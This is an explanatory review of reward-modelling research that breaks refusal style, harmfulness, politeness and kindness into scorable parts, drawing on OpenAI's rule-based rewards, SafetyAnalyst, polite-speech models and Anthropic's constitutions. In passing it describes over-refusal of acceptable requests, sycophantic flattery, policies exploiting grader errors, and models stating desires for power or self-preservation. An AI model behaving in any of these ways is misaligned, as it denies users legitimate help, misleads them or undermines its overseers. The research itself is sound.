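If someone asks a chatbot for malware, its developers usually want it to refuse briefly and without a lecture. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how a team at OpenAI trained models to do this. The team first wrote a policy that matched each kind of request to one of three responses:

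- a hard refusal, for requests such as advice on committing a crime, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply
- a soft refusal, for someone who wants to harm themselves, with an empathetic apology that acknowledges how the person feels
- compliance, for acceptable requests, including those that only sound dangerous.

They then wrote yes-or-no "propositions" about replies, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward adds these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model that had learned only from helpfulness comparisons:

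r(x, y) = r_help(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_N φ_N(x, y)

Most of the features φ are probabilities of single propositions. The others are probabilities that a reply belongs to a class such as "ideal", which the team calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.95 that a reply contains an apology, 0.98 that it refuses and 0.1 that it is free of judgmental language. The product is only 0.09, so the judgmental language removes most of the credit for the apology, which wouldn't happen if the three were added.

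To fit the weights, the team had a model write four replies of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and ranked the replies using the policy. They adjusted the weights so that the better reply in each pair scored at least one point higher wherever possible. For example, if the helpfulness model gave the malware 2 points and a clean refusal 0.5, the rules would have to add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the malware. Later tests suggested that about 300 prompts per category would have been enough, as expected from the estimation argument for a formula with about 20 weights. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

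Mu and colleagues compared this model with one trained on annotators' overall ratings of replies, from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Avoids unsafe content | Answers acceptable requests | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Overall human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
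| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, although the model with no safety training was only 1.3 points behind and the test included just 70 requests that called for refusal. The benefit was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where an outside classifier rated 95.2% of replies safe after training with the rules, compared with 85.7% without safety training. Training on overall human ratings did better on that measure, at 98.8%.

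The over-refusals in the second row may come from an imbalance in the training data rather than from the use of overall ratings. The first model trained on overall ratings refused every acceptable request in the evaluation because too few training examples paired a needless refusal with a low rating. The team added such examples by hand before training the model in the table, but some of the imbalance may have remained.

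### Why refusals were easy to split

The hardest part of judging "appropriate refusal" is deciding whether to refuse a request at all, and the team settled that in the policy before scoring any replies. The policy also defines an ideal hard refusal as a brief apology and a statement of inability, so a checklist for those two things restates the definition and can't leave out much.

Sorting the requests first also removes the difficulty in the frank-or-gentle example, where the same property helps in one context and hurts in another. A statement of inability raises the score when someone asks for malware and lowers it when someone asks how to kill a Python process. The sorting still requires some judgment. People agreed with the automatic labels on 90% of the requests marked for hard refusal and 85% of those marked for compliance.

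Soft refusals are closer to kindness, because one of their sub-concepts, "empathetic", is itself evaluative. With the default settings, the models did poorly on the style of these refusals, but they improved when Mu and colleagues trained them on more prompts that call for them. Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay. They suggest using rules for what is easy to check and human preferences for the rest.

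Later rubric rewards, such as those of Gunjal and colleagues, use new criteria for each prompt, so they don't need a policy that sorts requests into types. But the criteria for a good reply then depend on the language model that writes the rubric.

### Harmfulness

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) divides harmfulness into the possible consequences of answering a request. The system classifies requests and doesn't train a policy. A language model lists the people an answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It also labels how likely, how large and how immediate each effect is. The categories of harmful action come from a taxonomy of government and company policies, and the categories of effects are based on the work of the philosophers Bernard Gert and John Rawls.

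A formula adds up all the effects to give a harmfulness score:

H = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

Benefits count as negative, and γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. The system classifies the request as harmful if H is above zero. Li and colleagues fitted the 28 weights and discounts to 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests.

For "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", H is −0.05, so the system barely classifies the question as safe. The largest item is a social harm to people at risk of phishing, which adds 0.21 because the model labelled it highly likely. A financial loss to the same people adds only 0.07. The model labelled the loss more severe but less likely, and the fitted weights treat the two levels of severity alike. A developer who thinks severity should count for more can change those weights.

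Li and colleagues report a higher average F1 score than existing moderation systems. F1 is high when a classifier flags most harmful requests and few harmless ones. But most of the benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The last two columns of this table show the results on a benchmark that also has harmless requests:

| Classifier | Average over all benchmarks | Mixed benchmark, ordinary prompts | Mixed benchmark, adversarial prompts |
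|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst (decomposed) | 81.2 | 90.9 | 79.6 |
| WildGuard (undivided) | 71.7 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 (undivided) | 81.6 | 93.4 | 81.6 |

Both undivided classifiers did slightly better than SafetyAnalyst on the ordinary prompts and better on the adversarial ones. SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard on average comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that supplies more than half of the prompts and includes languages WildGuard handled badly. The evidence suggests that a decomposed system can judge harmfulness almost as well as undivided classifiers and give reasons that people can inspect, though SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard.

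Those reasons are less reliable than the final score. When Li and colleagues asked people to judge the system's lists, 76.5% of the ratings accepted the people listed as affected, but only 54.4% accepted the harmful effects. The score can still work because it adds up hundreds of effects, and mistakes about single effects may cancel out. It may also work because a long list of likely harms is a sign of a harmful request even when many items are wrong.

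Some factors in the fitted formula also matter less than its structure suggests. A benefit counts for about 7.6% as much as a comparable harm. When Li and colleagues shuffled the likelihood labels, the score on the ordinary prompts fell from 90.9 to 82.0, whereas shuffling the labels for severity, immediacy or benefits lowered it by at most one point. They suggest that the people or models who labelled the training requests gave too little thought to benefits. If so, the weights reproduce that bias and make it visible.

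Few of these parts are base properties, because calling an effect harmful, or saying that it substantially impairs someone's quality of life, is already an evaluation. The decomposition replaces one broad judgement about a request with many narrower ones about its consequences.

### Politeness

In 2020, psychologists Yoon and colleagues published a formula for politeness that predicts what people choose to say. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied it to chatbots in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. In a typical scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks a speaker how it tasted. The speaker privately rates the cake in stars, then chooses from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

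The model gives each phrase u a total utility with three parts:

U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)

- U_inf, for being informative, is the logarithm of the probability that the baker infers the true number of stars.
- U_soc, for being kind, is the average number of stars the baker will infer.
- U_pre, for how the speaker wishes to appear, is high if the baker infers the balance between informing and being kind that the speaker wants to project. A number φ represents that balance, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative).

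The ω's are the weights of the parts. The speaker chooses a phrase with probability proportional to exp(αU), so phrases with higher utility are more likely, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours them.

In an invented example, the cake deserves one star and the speaker doesn't care about appearances. The last three columns give the utility of each phrase when ω_inf and ω_soc have the values shown:

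| Phrase | Chance the baker infers 1 star | Average stars inferred | ω_inf = 0.8, ω_soc = 0.2 | Both 0.5 | ω_inf = 0.2, ω_soc = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.35 | 2.2 | −0.40 | **0.58** | 1.55 |
| "Amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | **2.92** |

A speaker who mainly wants to inform will say "terrible", and one who mainly wants to be kind will say "amazing". If the speaker gives both goals equal weight, the best choice is "not amazing", which hints at the truth without stating it.

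Yoon and colleagues found this pattern in people. They asked participants to be informative, kind or both, and those who tried to be both used more indirect phrases when describing bad work. The presentational part, or concern for appearances, had a large fitted weight of 0.62 for people trying to be informative, 0.54 for those trying to be both, and 0.44 for those trying to be kind.

This decomposes politeness successfully, at least for eight phrases and a star rating, but kindness remains one of the parts. The experimenters asked participants to be kind and left them to decide what that meant. The formula then represents kindness by the number of stars the listener infers, which makes the most flattering phrase the kindest. That may be good enough for a remark about a cake, but it doesn't help much with the grant applicant, since the brisk and quiet replies differ in ways unrelated to how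 many stars her proposal deserves.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the same formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Instructing a model to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted its fitted weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shifted people's weights. The fitted parameters also predicted held-out answers with half the average squared error of random parameters. But the held-out answers came from the same scenarios and phrases, so this doesn't show that the parameters would predict a model's answers to other scenarios or phrases.

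One result separates being kind from appearing kind. When Murthy and colleagues told models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, the weight on appearances rose, the weight on informing fell, and φ moved sharply towards kindness. They suggest that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, has this profile, with a high weight on appearing kind and little weight on informing or on actual kindness. They did not test this on models deliberately made sycophantic. A kindness score that could make this distinction would be valuable, because flattery and kindness often use the same words.

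Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while training two open models on preference data. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the preference dataset. The base model may therefore still determine much of the balance between frankness and comfort when a developer trains on kindness ratings.

They acknowledge that the method doesn't easily extend to ordinary conversation. When they had smaller models write their own phrases, the phrases didn't cover the full range of opinions. The three goals may also be the wrong ones for describing language models.

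### One general principle or many specific ones

Developers can also divide the instructions for a judge without dividing its score. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model reads a written principle and picks the better of two responses. Developers then train a preference model on its choices, and the preference model gives each response one number. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a list of specific principles works better than a single general principle.

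The specific principles targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, with four principles for each. The general version replaced them with nine wordings of roughly "do what's best for humanity". In the cleanest comparison, both preference models learned from the same questions and response pairs, so only the principles differed.

The specific list did slightly better on the traits it named and on closely related ones. The general principle did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, favouring the harmless response only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. But the general principle was better at recognising ordinary harmful responses, which the five traits don't cover. A version trained on a wider range of questions also beat a model trained on human ratings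 of helpfulness and harmlessness.

A specific principle gives more control over the traits it names, while a general one covers more of the traits that nobody thought to list. The general principle worked on the named traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, probably because the model has to rely on what it already knows to make the judgement. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so developers today are less likely to face that limit.

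When a judge decides what a principle means, its interpretation can be biased. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data, which may favour the perspectives that appear there most often, and that developers may struggle to detect this before release. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution has a similar drawback, because it leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

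More specific principles don't necessarily solve the problem, because many of them are evaluative too. *C3AI* (2025) selected 15 of 58 Anthropic principles to train a model, including "Benevolent Intent", "Cultural Sensitivity" and "Harm Reduction". Someone still has to decide what counts as benevolent, as they would with what is good for humanity.

### Rules and judgement in Claude's constitution

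Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies mainly on Claude's judgement. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot and a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when errors would be very costly, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. In other cases they prefer to explain the relevant considerations and let the model weigh them. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes them as putting less emphasis on ethical theory than on "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context".

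Askell and colleagues give the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as one example. Whether a reply recommends professional help is a base property, and in many conversations the recommendation is kind. They worry that a model trained to follow the rule even when it doesn't serve the person might learn the broader lesson that it should protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. They present this as their current understanding of how training generalises, and don't describe an experiment that tests it.

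They do come close to a rule for honesty. Claude should not tell even the white lies many people consider polite, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. In the cake example, this rules out "amazing" however much weight the speaker puts on kindness. Within that limit, the model has to decide what to emphasise. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently, Claude shouldn't tell them that nothing could have been done. But it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

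The constitution treats honesty as a limit on kindness, whereas in the polite-speech model, informing and being kind trade off against each other. The constitution doesn't split kindness into parts. Most of kindness also doesn't meet Askell and colleagues' conditions for using rules, since a clumsy reply to the grant applicant is rarely a disaster.

The constitution lists many of the same considerations about harm as SafetyAnalyst, including how likely and how severe the harm would be. It adds others, such as whether the person consented and whether the information is freely available anyway. But it gives them no fixed weights, so the model has to weigh them case by case.

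Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons in the constitution will make training more likely to produce good values. That is a reason to write the document this way, but it isn't evidence that an undivided reward model scores kindness more accurately. A developer could agree with everything in the constitution and still use separate scores to check how well a model follows it.

### Four tests for splitting a concept

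These cases and the earlier arguments about omission, shared errors and reward hacking suggest four tests of whether a concept can be split. The tests are this report's synthesis, not an established standard.

1. Raters agree on the parts without having to apply the whole concept. If people can score "respectful" only by asking whether the reply is kind, scoring the parts repeats the original judgement.
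2. The parts predict people's verdicts in new contexts. If Shapelessness is true, base properties will eventually fail this test.
3. An undivided model adds little to the parts. If its score improves the predictions, the list or the aggregation rule has missed something.
4. The match between the parts and people's verdicts survives optimisation, so that it still holds for replies from a policy trained on the parts.

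The table applies them to refusal style, meaning how a model words a refusal once it should refuse, and to kindness.

| Test | Refusal style | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the parts | Measured for a model against researchers (93.6%); unknown between people | Unknown |
| New contexts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Little added by an undivided model | Measured: it added about 7 points | Unknown |
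| Survives optimisation | Unknown | Unknown |

Refusal style has been tested less than its reputation as an easy case suggests. The largest grader matched the researchers' labels for the propositions 93.6% of the time, but on the same replies they used to tune it. The smallest grader matched them only 43.8% of the time. Independent raters would probably agree about most of the propositions, since most don't require a view about what makes a refusal good, but Mu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

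The second and fourth tests need people to judge style. The researchers who judged the final models recorded whether each reply refused or complied, and found good results after training, but did not rate how well the refusals were worded. Mu and colleagues measured style with the same propositions used in the reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors could have scored well on both the reward and the style measure. The grader's 94% accuracy makes this less likely than with the weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, but doesn't rule it out.

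The third test used a smaller set of models. Policies trained with the rules and the helpfulness-only reward model produced an ideal hard refusal 76.7% of the time. Replacing the helpfulness-only model with one that had also learned from overall safety ratings raised this to 83.5%. Using those ratings without the rules gave 93.8%, but that policy also refused many more acceptable requests, which may partly explain its better style. Even so, policies trained with the rules but without the ratings did not learn everything about style that could be learned from the ratings, even though the scoring used the rules' own propositions.

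None of the four results is known for kindness, and the two kinds of part are likely to do poorly on different tests. People should easily agree on whether a reply mentions the eight months, but that property has no obvious counterpart in a reply to a bereaved user or a nervous student. "Takes the person's loss seriously" applies much better to the bereaved user, but raters may disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about kindness. The polite-speech experiments don't settle either question, because they predict which of eight phrases a speaker will choose, not how kind a listener finds a reply.

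A company could make kindness easier to split by defining it in a policy, as OpenAI did with refusals. The policy might say that a kind reply to a rejected applicant acknowledges the work, offers one next step and gives no unrequested criticism. Raters would then agree more often, and a checklist would predict their verdicts well. But they would be judging whether a reply follows the policy, and the applicant could still find a reply that follows it perfectly unkind.
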